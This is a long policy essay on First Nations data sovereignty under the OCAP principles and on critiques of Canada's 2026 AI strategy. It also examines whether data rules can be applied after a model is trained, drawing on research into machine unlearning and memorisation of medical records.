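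Control covers every stage, from deciding what data to collect through destroying it. Elsipogtog would help design the study before the university applied for funding, and would see the findings before publication. The university would have to ask Elsipogtog again before later using the same X-rays to train an AI model.

Access means that Elsipogtog can get data about itself, whoever holds it, and decide who else sees it. The university would have to return its results in a form the community could use. Federal records can be hard to get. FNIGC reports that First Nations sometimes have to file a formal request, which costs $5, even for a list of their own members.

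Possession concerns who physically holds the data, and FNIGC calls it the mechanism for protecting ownership and control. If the university has the only copy of the X-rays and breaks the contract, Elsipogtog has to complain or sue. Elsipogtog could instead keep the X-rays on its own server, let researchers work on them there, and close their accounts the same day if they break the contract. The federal government is concerned about American clouds for much the same reason.

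FNIGC warns against treating the four principles as a checklist. For example, having a First Nations researcher on the team doesn't make a study compliant, because that person isn't accountable to the community's leaders. Each First Nation also interprets the principles in its own way, which is consistent with self-government but leaves outsiders unsure how to comply. FNIGC's *Barriers and Levers for the Implementation of OCAP™* (2014) says there is little specific guidance on this. A hospital network that deals with fifty First Nations might have to follow a different set of rules for each.

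FNIGC registered OCAP as a trademark in 2012 because so many people were misusing the term. It conceded that trademark law fit awkwardly with First Nations ideas about property.

### Why individual consent is not enough

Privacy law mostly protects identifiable people. Once a hospital has removed enough identifying details from its records, it can usually share them more freely. Under OCAP, the community still has a say, because the records may continue to describe it.

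The difference became obvious when Health Canada gave First Nations prescription data to Brogan, a consulting firm that offered it for sale to drug companies. The department had detailed records because it pays for medicines for many First Nations people. When it began releasing them in 2001, it had removed people's names but left in information that identified their communities.

First Nations learned of the arrangement only in 2007, after Health Canada had agreed to extend it for another five years. The department argued that there was no privacy to protect because the data didn't include names, and that Brogan could have obtained it through an access-to-information request. In return for the data, Brogan gave Health Canada some data analysis. Brogan became part of the global company IMS Health in 2010, and the data was still on sale when FNIGC described the case in 2014.

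Even if nobody ever identified a patient, a buyer could have learned that people in a particular community took a lot of antidepressants or opioids, and an employer or insurer might then treat everybody from there with suspicion. FNIGC gives a real example of financial harm from Barrow, Alaska. In the 1970s, researchers announced unflattering findings about alcoholism there at a press conference in Philadelphia, and the town's credit rating suffered, which hurt even residents who had never met the researchers.

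OCAP therefore requires a community's consent as well as the individual's. Both the patient and Elsipogtog can refuse to take part in the wrist study. FNIGC says First Nations data projects protect personal privacy at least as well as the law requires, so a council's approval shouldn't override a patient's refusal.

The right approach is less clear when patients want to take part but the community objects. A patient can show an X-ray to anyone, but if 300 people from Elsipogtog each donate one, the collection also reveals information about neighbours who didn't. A reasonable compromise would let people donate their records but require the community's permission before anyone publishes results that name Elsipogtog.

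Some researchers complain that OCAP stifles or biases research. FNIGC replies that all research ethics involves weighing benefits against harms, and that First Nations are best placed to do this for themselves. That is a good answer when outsiders are studying arthritis, but less convincing when the study is about how a council spends its housing budget, because the council could block criticism of itself. A research committee independent of the council would help, and some First Nations organisations already have review committees.

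OCAP also tries to address the problem that people sometimes can't refuse consent without losing something they need. Someone who won't fill in the federal form for Indian status doesn't get that legal status, and many benefits depend on it. Communities face similar pressure. A standard federal funding agreement for 2020–21 required a First Nation to give Canada a permanent, irrevocable licence to use any intellectual property arising from the agreement "for any Crown purpose". Most First Nations signed it unchanged, according to FNIGC, perhaps because they feared losing the money.

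OCAP is compatible with data sharing. Statistics Canada has linked the Indian Register, the federal list of people with status, to tax records, and the law did not require it to ask First Nations. First Nations in Ontario, Manitoba, British Columbia and Nova Scotia have linked the same register to provincial health records to improve care, but only after getting permission from the First Nations concerned. FNIGC sees value in linking data as long as First Nations are central to the decision.

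### The legal case for First Nations control

First Nations argue that governing data is part of governing themselves. A government that runs a clinic needs to know how many patients have diabetes, and another government that controls that information also has some control over the clinic.

The argument rests partly on section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which recognises and affirms existing Aboriginal and treaty rights. Under the Supreme Court's 1990 *Sparrow* decision, the Crown must justify any infringement of section 35 rights. FNIGC maintains that these rights include self-government, and that self-government includes data sovereignty.

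This goes further than the Supreme Court has. In *Pamajewon*, a 1996 case about gambling on reserves, the court assumed that section 35 could cover self-government but didn't decide whether it does. It left the general question open again in 2024, when it upheld a federal law recognising Indigenous authority over child welfare. Section 35 could plausibly extend to a constitutional right to govern data, but a First Nation that went to court over its hospital records couldn't be sure of winning.

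The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples provides further support by affirming the rights to self-determination, self-government, and control over cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Canada voted against the declaration in 2007 but endorsed it fully in 2016. A 2021 federal Act requires the government to take all measures necessary to make Canadian law consistent with it.

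Ottawa also promised sufficient, sustainable support for Indigenous data sovereignty in Measure 30 of the action plan it published under the Act in June 2023, according to AFN's *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025). The promise is politically useful, but it doesn't give Elsipogtog a veto over anyone's use of an X-ray.

### Where federal law falls short

Federal records laws don't recognise OCAP. The Privacy Act protects individuals, and the Access to Information Act lets people request most other government records, including data about First Nations once officials have removed personal details.

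The federal access-to-information law has an exception for information that another government supplies in confidence. If the city of Moncton sends Ottawa a confidential report on its water pipes, Ottawa normally has to keep it confidential. The same report from Elsipogtog First Nation would not get this protection, because the exception covers only the Indigenous governments that the Act names. As of 2022, most of these had modern treaties or self-government agreements. Nova Scotia and Alberta recognise all First Nations as governments in their own access laws, so the narrower federal approach is not technically necessary.

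Expanding the federal list would help, but it wouldn't have stopped the Brogan sale. Health Canada got the prescription data from pharmacists, not First Nations governments, so the exception wouldn't have applied. FNIGC concludes that Parliament would also have to protect data about First Nations that comes from other sources.

In the meantime, First Nations rely on contracts, a few of which work well. FNIGC considers them a stopgap because a contract can't override a statute. The safest option is to move the data from the federal government to a First Nations organisation or to a private steward that access laws don't cover.

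FNIGC's 2022 paper proposes an easier arrangement, in which Ottawa would store the data like a bank and First Nations, as the account holders, would decide who could use it. FNIGC thinks this might need only a change of policy, since a steward would not legally "control" the records. But its 2014 paper warned that no agreement with a federal department could avoid the access law. The earlier view seems safer, because a court would probably look at what officials could actually do with the files, whatever the policy called their role. A First Nation with sensitive data would therefore want Parliament to change the law first.

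Canada's main research-ethics policy mentions OCAP, but as FNIGC quoted it in 2014, it told researchers to check that following OCAP was consistent with their institution's policies. FNIGC objects that this leaves universities to judge what is good for First Nations.

### A national network of data centres

Most First Nations are too small to do all this alone. In 2016 the chiefs called for ten regional information governance centres, and the 2018 federal budget provided $2.5 million to design a national plan. FNIGC delivered the plan, *A First Nations Data Governance Strategy*, in 2020.

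These centres would be more like statistics offices working for First Nations than data centres full of GPUs. If Elsipogtog wanted to know whether its diabetes programme was working, its regional centre could obtain the provincial records, check and link them, and explain the results. It could also hold the data on Elsipogtog's behalf and refuse access to anyone without permission. A national centre would set common standards so that diabetes figures from New Brunswick could be compared with those from Manitoba.

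FNIGC chose regional centres because it didn't think a single national institution could serve all 630-plus First Nations communities. A separate office for each would be too expensive. The 2021 budget set aside $73.5 million over three years for the strategy, according to Mondaq's *The Federal 2021 Budget Commitments to Support Indigenous Communities and Businesses*. Divided equally, that is about $39,000 a year per community, which wouldn't pay for an experienced data analyst or a secure server.

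The money first funded ten regional teams, which asked First Nations what they wanted their centres to do, and a national team at FNIGC. It ran out on 31 March 2025. That November, the AFN called for a second phase of funding for demonstration projects that would help working centres open sooner.

The network is still incomplete in 2026. FNIGC's web page *First Nations Data Governance Strategy* describes a network that First Nations are building and offers a video of what a fully working centre would be like. The Government of British Columbia's *Supporting the creation of the BC Regional Information Governance Centre* calls the province's centre "emerging". Alberta is further ahead because its First Nations leaders voted to create a centre in 2010, long before the national strategy.

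First Nations want the centres so that the federal government has less control over their data, but they need the federal government to pay for them. FNIGC gets most of its revenue from federal contracts. Long-term funding that a minister couldn't easily cancel would make the centres more independent, and the centres would need such funding before hospitals could rely on them to hold records for decades.

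### Inuit, Métis and international principles

OCAP belongs to First Nations, and FNIGC objects when governments apply it to all Indigenous peoples for convenience. Inuit and Métis have different histories and institutions. Inuit left the joint health survey before its 2002–03 round. In 2018 their national organisation, Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, published a research strategy. The strategy calls for Inuit access, ownership and control over data, as part of a wider demand that Inuit govern research in their homeland.

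The Manitoba Métis Federation uses OCAS, which replaces the "possession" in OCAP with "stewardship", meaning looking after the data responsibly. A federal project that covered First Nations, Inuit and Métis but promised only to "respect OCAP" would therefore overlook Inuit and Métis.

Internationally, the best-known principles are CARE: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019 in response to the FAIR principles, which many scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of Nuu-chah-nulth DNA could meet every FAIR principle even if researchers had broken a promise to the people who gave the DNA.

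CARE is broader than OCAP. It covers whether a project benefits the people concerned and reflects their values, while OCAP is more specific about who holds the data. A company could more easily claim to follow CARE, because "collective benefit" is open to interpretation and CARE doesn't require anyone to give up physical possession of the data. But CARE can apply in New Zealand or Peru, where OCAP has no standing, and a First Nation can use both.

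### Difficulties that First Nations raise themselves

Possession of data is expensive, and many First Nations lack secure servers, fast internet or trained staff. FNIGC points out that data governance can also seem abstract to leaders dealing with unsafe drinking water and poor housing. Federal privacy and access laws written for government departments don't apply to First Nations governments, and many communities had no privacy rules of their own when FNIGC examined the problem in 2014. Moving health records from a well-protected hospital to an office without a security specialist could leave patients worse off. For these reasons, FNIGC accepts outside stewards for now and treats training as part of OCAP.

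The data is also scattered. The federal department for Indigenous affairs alone held 210 data banks about First Nations in 2013. Provinces hold most health and school records, and universities and museums hold other data. Each institution has different rules, so a First Nation may have to negotiate with a dozen of them to get complete data about its own people.

They would also have to agree on which data belongs to First Nations. FNIGC defines First Nations data to include information about traditional lands and waters as well as people. Taken literally, this could cover data from a federal gauge on almost any river in Canada, which a town downstream might rely on for flood warnings. FNIGC accepts that Ottawa also has legitimate needs, and suggests a joint committee to decide which data belongs to whom.

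More than half of people with Indian status lived off reserve in the 2021 census. The FNIGC strategy includes them, but its main health survey covers reserves and northern communities. A hospital in Halifax may not know that a patient is from Elsipogtog, and identifying patients by postal code would miss anyone who had moved. The Indian Register can help identify them, but it leaves out First Nations people without status. If a patient has one parent from Elsipogtog and another from Eskasoni, in Nova Scotia, someone has to decide which community governs the record, or whether both do.

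The conflict with open data is probably the hardest to resolve. Governments increasingly publish data that anyone can use and share without restriction. FNIGC calls this laudable in many ways because it makes governments more transparent. But an open licence lets people use data for purposes its publisher never imagined, while OCAP requires permission for each new purpose. If Ottawa put community-level health figures online under an open licence, a First Nation could not realistically get back the copies people had already downloaded.

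One compromise is to publish national totals openly and require a request for figures on individual communities. FNIGC does something similar, offering free statistics online and a separate data centre for researchers who need more detail. Recordings of songs and stories are harder to handle this way because they can't be combined into a national total, so the community has to decide whether to let people copy the recording itself.

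## The critique in Open Canada

The October 2026 critique of "AI for All" in the magazine Open Canada makes two main claims. The first is that governance should begin before anyone collects data or designs a system, and that the strategy starts that conversation too late. The second is that control by Canada is not the same as control by the peoples whose data and lands are involved.

Open Canada is the magazine of the Canadian International Council, a foreign affairs think tank. In foreign affairs, "sovereignty" usually means a state's independence from other states. In April, the magazine published a more conventional piece arguing that Canada could make AI serve "not just market interests, but the public good". That piece treats Canadians as a single public, an assumption the October critique disputes.

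Ottawa could satisfy either claim without the other. It could involve First Nations from the start but still make every decision itself, or design everything first and then give them the power to refuse it. AIDA, the failed AI bill, would have introduced rules fairly early, but the AFN complained that the government had drafted it without consulting First Nations.

### The argument about timing

Suppose New Brunswick joins VITAL and the Moncton firm applies to train its model on the province's X-rays. If officials ask Elsipogtog at that point, the community can agree, refuse or set conditions, but others will already have chosen wrist fractures as the problem and a commercial product as the goal. If officials had asked two years earlier, Elsipogtog might have wanted something different, such as a tool to help nurses at its health centre decide which patients need to drive to Moncton.

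To turn cases like this into a general conclusion, the argument needs roughly these steps:

1. Early decisions about what to build, which data to collect and who will hold it settle much of what later happens to the people in the data.
2. Under the strategy, governments and companies are making those decisions while officials are still working out the rules for data.
3. Anyone who joins later can only adjust or refuse what others have designed.
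4. So First Nations need to take part before the design and the data collection begin.

There is good evidence that the rules are coming late. ISED expects data governance to "mature" while the health projects go ahead, and it closed applications for the public supercomputer before the strategy came out. In PolCommTech's November podcast episode, *Indigenous Governance, Digital Sovereignty and AI Policy* (2026), FNIGC's chief executive, Jonathan Dewar, discussed gaps in the supercomputer programme, five months after applicants had submitted their designs.

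For a small community, the power to refuse late in the process can't replace early involvement. A refusal would force the Moncton firm to redesign its product only if the firm needed Elsipogtog's X-rays, and it probably wouldn't. If Elsipogtog has about 3,000 people in a province of roughly 860,000, it might account for 700 of the firm's 200,000 X-rays, which the firm could delete with hardly any effect. Refusing would protect the community's data but give it almost no influence over the product, which might end up in its health centre anyway.

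The order also matters less if engineers can cheaply add data rules to a finished system, because starting late on the rules would then be only a nuisance. Otherwise, the problems caused by the delay may be permanent.

Canadian law already requires early consultation in some cases. In *Haida Nation*, the Supreme Court held that governments must consult when considering decisions that could harm Aboriginal rights, even if those rights haven't been proved in court. The Court said in 2010 that this duty can extend to high-level strategic decisions, but held in 2018 that it doesn't apply to making legislation. A national strategy that directs money to particular projects looks more like a strategic decision than a statute. A First Nation would still need a credible claim that section 35 covers its data, and whether it does is an open question.

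People outside First Nations traditions have also complained about the timing. The political scientist Wendy Wong, in *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, calls it unwise, "if not simply irresponsible", to embrace AI wholesale before working out how to govern it. Wong thinks the strategy mistakes the problem for a lack of access to AI, when Canadians are already surrounded by it, from chatbots to facial recognition.

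Parliament could address Wong's criticism by passing good laws before promoting adoption. If Parliament wrote those laws alone, they wouldn't be enough for First Nations, whose objection is partly about who writes them.

### The argument about whose sovereignty

Sovereignty over data means having authority over how people use it. The strategy leaves that authority with Canadian governments, companies and institutions. Many First Nations hold that they never gave up their own authority. If they are right, a system that Canada considers fully sovereign can fail to give First Nations any authority over their data.

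The government's newest definition illustrates the point. In late November, ISED updated the guide to the Compute Access Fund to say what counts as a sovereign compute provider. According to Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, a provider must meet four conditions:

- It is incorporated in Canada.
- It has "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority".
- It operates its computing infrastructure in Canada.
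- It processes and stores data in Canada.

A company owned by a First Nation could presumably meet all four conditions, so the definition doesn't exclude First Nations from the business. But a Toronto-owned provider would still meet them if a customer trained a model on Elsipogtog's health records without the community's permission, because the conditions cover only the company and its machines.

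Geist also finds the definition inadequate, but for a different reason. He argues that it falls short of the government's own standard for data sovereignty. If ISED fixed that by, for example, excluding every provider that an American court could reach, the change would not affect the customer holding Elsipogtog's records.

Provinces seem to be using "sovereignty" in the same way. The Indigenous-owned technology company Animikii points out that Saskatchewan based its data-centre framework on "sovereignty" but meant Canadian sovereignty, and only "encouraged" partnership with Indigenous peoples. New Brunswick has opened its own consultation. Animikii asks whether provinces mean only that data should stay in the country, or whether Indigenous nations will be able to give or withhold their free, prior and informed consent. That phrase comes from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous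 Peoples, and "prior" means that consent must be sought beforehand.

The fullest account of the disagreement over the word is Hogan-Stacey's (2026) *Beneath the cloud, the land*, an essay for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank. Hogan-Stacey argues that policymakers talk a great deal about digital sovereignty but less about how it fits with the government's promises of reconciliation and Indigenous self-determination.

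Hogan-Stacey compares definitions of digital sovereignty and data sovereignty. Digital sovereignty usually means a state's right to a digital space that its citizens control and can use, that reflects its values, and that is secure from other states. FNIGC defines data sovereignty as a First Nation's recognised right to exercise authority over its own affairs, including "non-intervention, and freedom from interference in internal affairs". The definitions are very similar. Carney could use FNIGC's wording almost unchanged to describe Canada's relationship with Washington, while a First Nation would use it to describe its relationship with Ottawa.

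Hogan-Stacey writes from a Haudenosaunee perspective. The Haudenosaunee, or Six Nations, are a confederacy that includes the Mohawk and the Cayuga, and they have long asserted their sovereignty. In 1923 the Cayuga chief Deskaheh travelled to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to recognise it, but the League never took up the case.

The Mohawk community of Akwesasne lies across Ontario, Quebec and New York State, which makes the Canadian border an awkward boundary for its data. Suppose its people kept all their language recordings on one server on the New York side. Under a Canadian data residency rule, the recordings would have left the country, although the community would see them as still at home. If the server were in Toronto under a Canadian company's control, the recordings would satisfy the rule, but the community might have no say over them. The border still matters in practice because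 an American court could reach the New York server more easily, but Akwesasne might reasonably want to weigh that risk for itself.

Canadian control over data doesn't ensure First Nations control, even though First Nations people are Canadians with voting and legal rights. Other Canadians can easily outvote Indigenous peoples, and until 1960 most First Nations people with status could not vote in federal elections without giving that status up. Ottawa has also accepted the principle of Indigenous authority over data by endorsing the UN declaration and promising to support Indigenous data sovereignty. It can still dispute how far First Nations' authority extends, but it can't very well say that Canadian control is enough.

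### How much control is enough

Critics who agree on the problem would accept quite different solutions. The least demanding is to write OCAP into the strategy. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, found that the strategy never mentions OCAP. But the clinic welcomes the spending on compute, skills, health data and open-source AI, and says many of these commitments match what it asked for in 2025.

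The omission of OCAP is telling, since the principles are nearly thirty years old and ISED would not have had to invent them. But mentioning them would achieve little on its own. Canada's research-ethics policy mentions them and still leaves the final judgement to universities. The principles would have force if ISED made following them a condition of funding, as it did with sovereignty when it screened bids for the supercomputer. VITAL could then lose funding for ignoring a First Nation's refusal.

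*Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an October open letter from AI by All, also calls for permanent representation of Indigenous peoples and civil society on the Prime Minister's new National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The page listed no signatures when it went up, so the letter is weak evidence that many people support the proposal.

A council seat would help First Nations learn of plans earlier, because members may hear of them before the public does. It would do less to give them control, because one member among many can lose every vote and couldn't consent on behalf of every First Nation. Hogan-Stacey argues that these discussions must follow local protocols and involve the First Nations that collectively hold the rights. On that view, even a good national representative can't give permission on Elsipogtog's behalf.

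Keyvan Maleki proposes a stricter standard in the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Who Actually Decides?*, which compares data governance with water governance. Maleki's principle is that "recognition without control is not sovereignty", and the test is who actually decides, whose interests prevail, and whether communities keep control when it becomes costly. Maleki applies this test to "AI for All" and to Wonder Valley, a huge, contested data-centre project on First Nations territory in Alberta.

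The part about cost is the most useful, because it is easy to let people decide when nothing is at stake. Suppose a drug company offers New Brunswick $20 million for a research centre, on condition that VITAL includes records from every community in the province, and Elsipogtog refuses. The community has control if the province leaves its records out and risks losing the money, but has only been consulted if the province accepts the deal with those records included. As written, Pillar 2 would not pass this test, since it promises support for self-determination without saying that anyone may refuse. VITAL's Indigenous-governed platform might pass, but nobody will know until a refusal costs someone money.

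Maleki's principle is too strict if it means that only full control counts. Canada can't make its own GPUs, so it wouldn't be sovereign by that standard either. ISED aims only for a "meaningful degree" of control, and it would be fair for First Nations to aim for the same, with the most control where the data is most sensitive.

PolCommTech's interview with Dewar focuses on institutions. Dewar treats OCAP as a foundation for thinking about data sovereignty, collective rights and accountability, and describes how First Nations are building the organisations and skills to put it into practice. The other proposals probably depend on this one, because a First Nation that wins the right to refuse still needs someone who can read a long data agreement and notice a clause that lets the company keep the trained model.

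Beyond data, the interview also covers how AI is blurring the line between a tool and a decision-maker. CHARTWatch warns a nurse, who decides what to do. Suppose a hospital instead let software decide which patients get a bed in intensive care, and had trained it entirely on patients from Toronto. Nobody would have needed Elsipogtog's permission to build the software, since it used none of the community's data, but it could still misjudge patients from Elsipogtog whose health differs from that of people in Toronto. Permission to use data doesn't settle who is accountable for such a mistake.

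The geneticist Krystal Tsosie raised a related issue in July at a gathering on Indigenous AI at Mila, the Montréal institute. She was concerned with whether communities govern what their data becomes (Nichols, 2026, *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*). A community might own its X-rays and still have no rights in the model a company made from them.

To see how far apart these proposals are, suppose the government adopted each one alone and Elsipogtog then wanted to keep its patients' X-rays out of the Moncton firm's model:

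| Change | Could Elsipogtog keep the X-rays out? |
|---|---|
| Parliament passes AI laws before promoting adoption, which would meet Wong's objection | Only if the laws give communities that power |
| ISED adds OCAP to the strategy, filling the gap CIPPIC found | Only if funding depends on compliance |
| Indigenous peoples get permanent seats on the national council, as AI by All asks | Not directly; a member could only argue for it |
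| First Nations run their own data institutions, as Dewar describes | Yes for copies they hold, but not for the hospital's copy |
| Communities keep control even when it is costly, as Maleki's test requires | Yes |

Only the last change guarantees that a community can refuse. It would also require the government to give up the most, because a community of a few thousand people could hold up part of a national health project. In this case the effect would be small, because VITAL could leave out 700 X-rays and continue. It would be larger if many communities refused, or if a rare disease were concentrated in one that did.

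The essay and the interview both come from FNIGC, so they are not independent of each other. FNIGC's *Skylee-Storm Hogan-Stacey* describes Hogan-Stacey as a researcher who joined its Data Sovereignty Research Collaborative in 2024. FNIGC would also gain money and influence if Ottawa paid for First Nations data institutions. But it has unusual expertise, and CIPPIC, Maleki and Animikii raised similar concerns from outside it.

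### What the government could say in reply

Neither the government nor a national First Nations organisation appears to have responded publicly to the Open Canada critique. The closest official comment came three months earlier, when Nichols reported that Solomon had acknowledged "scar tissue" over data at the Mila gathering. *An Indigenous AI framework* (Riehl, 2026) covered the minister's remarks on pace and trust and reported that the AFN was developing its own recommendations on AI. Those recommendations could matter more than any of the essays, because the chiefs who direct the AFN have a political mandate.

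Rebecca Chartrand, an MP in the governing Liberal party whom Carney made minister of northern and Arctic affairs in 2025, also attended the gathering and has made much the same point as the critics. In *Shaping the Future of AI in the North*, Chartrand (2026) wrote that Indigenous communities must be at the table as AI is "designed, trained, and deployed", and warned of a history of top-down systems built about Indigenous peoples without them. This is close to the critique's claim about timing but weaker on control, since a place at the table may not include a vote.

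The government can also point to the Indigenous leaders it heard from, its commitments in Pillar 2, and VITAL's Indigenous-governed platform. These are more than token efforts, particularly the platform.

The public consultation is weaker evidence. ISED counted more than 11,300 participants and over 64,600 responses, so the average participant answered about six of the 26 questions. Software then analysed the responses for sentiment, keywords and topics. This is a sensible way to summarise thousands of comments, but consulting another government normally means negotiating with it. This process would treat a submission from Elsipogtog's chief and council the same as one from a student in Calgary.

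The rest of the government's case has to be inferred from the strategy. Its best argument is probably that Canadian control has to come first. An agreement between Elsipogtog and Ottawa about the community's records would be easier to enforce if the provider holding them were beyond the reach of American courts. The Nuu-chah-nulth blood samples were harder to recover once they had gone to Utah and then Oxford.

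This is a good reason for First Nations to want Canadian data centres, but it doesn't justify delaying their authority over their records. Health Canada released the prescription data to Brogan under Canadian law, with no foreign court involved. Ottawa could also require a provider both to answer to Canadian courts and to follow the instructions of the First Nation whose records it holds.

Another inferred reply is that Canada can't wait. ISED says it must carry out the strategy "with urgency", because the countries that lead in AI will increasingly shape technological standards, supply chains and the balance of power. Reaching agreement with more than 630 communities could take decades, and by then foreign companies would have set the standards.

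But VITAL could start without all 630 agreements. It could begin with the communities that want to join and leave out the records of those that haven't answered, where it can identify those records. ISED's own reasoning also counts against rushing, since it argues that people have to use AI to benefit from it and won't use it until they trust it. Building the system sooner won't make Elsipogtog's people use it if they don't trust it.

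Some Indigenous writers also think there is still time to change the strategy. In *Building Canada's AI Advantage Through Indigenous Innovation*, Canavera and Chartrand (2026) see an opportunity to shape it into "something truly Canadian" if governments and investors look beyond the established universities and technology centres. This is Lynnsey Chartrand, not the MP. Canavera's earlier article, *How Data Unites Canada's Arctic, AI, and Ocean Ambitions* (2026), argued that the strategy and Canada's Arctic policy both require Indigenous data sovereignty as a foundational priority. That is a generous reading of the AI strategy, whose passage on Indigenous peoples doesn't use the word "sovereignty", but it gives the government a way to accept the criticism without abandoning its plan. In November, *IA et désinformation*, from the parliamentary broadcaster CPAC, reported that Indigenous leaders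 were still calling for sovereignty over their data.

The government's final defence of the strategy is its promise to keep revising it. Less than six months after the launch, it rewrote the Compute Access Fund's rules in favour of Canadian-owned providers, so it can change course quickly when Canadian technology companies want something. But none of the four conditions in the new definition gives First Nations a say over their data. ISED could have added a fifth, requiring providers to respect a First Nation's terms for any of its data they hold.

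## Whether data rules can be added after an AI system is built

ISED could still add that fifth condition, and providers could start following it within weeks. But it would come too late for an X-ray that a company had already used to train a model. The critics' claim about timing is right for a few decisions, mostly about labelling records, training models and sharing copies. It is much weaker for rules about who may log in, what they pay and how often someone checks on them.

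### One X-ray, from the hospital to the market

Suppose Anne, who is from Elsipogtog First Nation, breaks her wrist. A hospital in Moncton X-rays it and saves the image with her name, date of birth, postal code and diagnosis. Anne has little choice about creating this record, because refusing the X-ray would mean worse care, and nobody asks the First Nation for consent. The hospital can correct mistakes in the record, but it has to keep it for years in case another doctor needs it.

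The hospital also decides whether to ask Anne if she is First Nations and which community she belongs to. Manitoba's hospitals ask patients about race, ethnicity and Indigenous identity, and governance agreements cover how the health system uses the answers, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *First Nations, Inuit and Métis initiatives*. If the Moncton hospital doesn't ask, nobody can reliably find Elsipogtog's records later to study them or leave them out.

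Next, the province links the X-ray to Anne's prescriptions and earlier hospital stays. The province can decline to do this, but Elsipogtog can refuse only if an existing agreement gives it that right. A technician can undo the link by deleting the table that matches the records, but that won't delete copies of the linked file or retract anything researchers have published using it.

The province then replaces Anne's name with a random code. Patients can rarely refuse this step, and few would want to. The province can find and withdraw Anne's record only while it keeps the key that matches codes to names, but destroying the key would better protect her privacy. Similarly, deleting the field that identifies her community, Elsipogtog, makes the file safer to share but makes it nearly impossible for the community to withdraw its records.

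The Moncton firm now applies to use the data. The province, an ethics board or the platform's managers can refuse, and so can Elsipogtog if it has a contract. If the firm works on a secure platform, the managers can close its account the same day. If it has downloaded a copy, they have to trust it to delete the file, which some agreements require. IFSD, an Ottawa research institute, promises in its *Research Ethics* that any First Nation can withdraw from a project at any time and have the data it shared destroyed.

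That promise works well for a spreadsheet, but destroying the X-ray doesn't change a model the firm has already trained. Elsipogtog could have refused before training started, but refusing afterward would require the firm to cooperate and probably to spend money.

Finally, the firm sells its product to clinics, and Elsipogtog's health centre can decline to buy it. The firm can replace the model everywhere at once if it runs on the firm's own cloud account, but if clinics have installed their own copies, the firm has to persuade each one to update. Canada wants downloaded models because a foreign government can't easily take them away, but that also makes them hard for Elsipogtog to withdraw.

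### Why nobody can subtract one patient

A small example shows why the firm can't find out how much Anne's X-ray changed the model and reverse the change.

A simple model might have one adjustable number, which starts at 0.50. After each X-ray, training moves the number a tenth of the way towards 1 if the wrist is broken, or a tenth of the way towards 0 if it isn't. Anne's broken wrist moves it to 0.55. The next patient's wrist is fine, so the number drops by 0.055 to 0.495. Without Anne's X-ray, the second patient's would have moved it from 0.50 to 0.45. Subtracting the 0.05 that Anne's X-ray added gives 0.445 instead of 0.45, because her X-ray also changed the size of the next patient's step.

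The correction is easy to work out with two patients. But the firm's model has millions of numbers that affect one another, and training runs through 200,000 X-rays many times, so Anne's small effect influences every later adjustment. Federated training doesn't avoid this, because the adjusted numbers that leave New Brunswick would still reflect her data.

### What a file without names can still do

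Removing names protects people. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) checked a medical language model's output against the original notes and found that a model trained on records with identifying details left in repeated some of them. But a file without names can still harm a community, as the Brogan sale and the press conference about Barrow showed. This can happen even if the data is accurate and nobody means any harm.

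Suppose people everywhere break their wrists at the same rate, two per 1,000 a year. Elsipogtog, with about 3,000 people, would average six broken wrists a year. By chance alone, it would have eleven or more in about one year out of 23. A researcher who chose such a year would report a rate nearly double the average or higher. Readers might then look to drinking or violence to explain a difference caused by chance.

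Combining five years of data makes a fluke of that size very unlikely, and *Competing interests*, a review of Indigenous data sovereignty in digital health, suggests pooling several years when populations are small. Somebody from the community could also point out that the health centre's ramp was icy that winter. Either fix works only before publication, because employers and insurers may remember the first version even if the journal corrects it.

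An AI system can do similar damage without publishing anything. Say a hospital trains software to predict which patients will miss follow-up appointments, and uses the predictions to decide whom to book first. Patients from Elsipogtog miss more appointments because the hospital is a long drive away. The software learns this pattern from postal codes and moves every patient from Elsipogtog down the list, including those who have never missed an appointment. Removing Anne's record would change almost nothing, because her neighbours' records contain the same pattern. The hospital would have to stop using postal codes and check that the software wasn't inferring where patients live from other data, such as the name of their clinic.

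### Making models forget

Computer scientists have been trying to make trained models behave as if they had never seen particular data, without retraining them from scratch. This is called machine unlearning. Research from 2026 suggests that the methods aren't yet good enough for a hospital to rely on.

In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 8,820 patient notes and tried four methods of making it forget randomly chosen patients. Two methods kept the model useful, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 on factual questions about the remaining patients, but scored below 0.15 on forgetting. A third scored above 0.9 on forgetting but about zero on usefulness, because the model had started repeating itself. The fourth did better when it removed up to 15% of the patients, but broke down in the same way at 20%.

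When the two gentler methods removed many people with the same disease, the model got worse at answering questions about the others who had it. It scored about 0.83 on questions about the remaining cancer patients after 441 were removed, but only about 0.37 after 2,205 were removed, although it still did well on other diseases. If a rare illness were concentrated in one First Nation and the community withdrew its records, a developer using one of these methods could make the model worse for everybody else with that illness.

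A whole community could realistically withdraw its data at once, and *REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that includes this case. The test used records from a Boston hospital to predict ten common diagnoses. It compared four methods of forgetting records, with removals ranging from 64 records to large groups, as might happen when a data-sharing agreement expires. The results also showed a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness.

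Information that seems to have been removed from a model can sometimes be recovered. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model fake Canadian postal codes and social insurance numbers for 400 invented people, then tested five ways of removing them. With full access to the model's internals, they could recover up to 97% of the postal codes it had supposedly forgotten. Removed information can also return quickly if someone trains the model further. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, consider this a particular worry for models that anyone can download, but their own removal method resists it much better.

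But the best evidence on how much medical models memorise about patients is fairly reassuring. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 228,508 hospital patients, without names. They trained a second version after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. The label was unrelated to the patient's health, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising patients' records.

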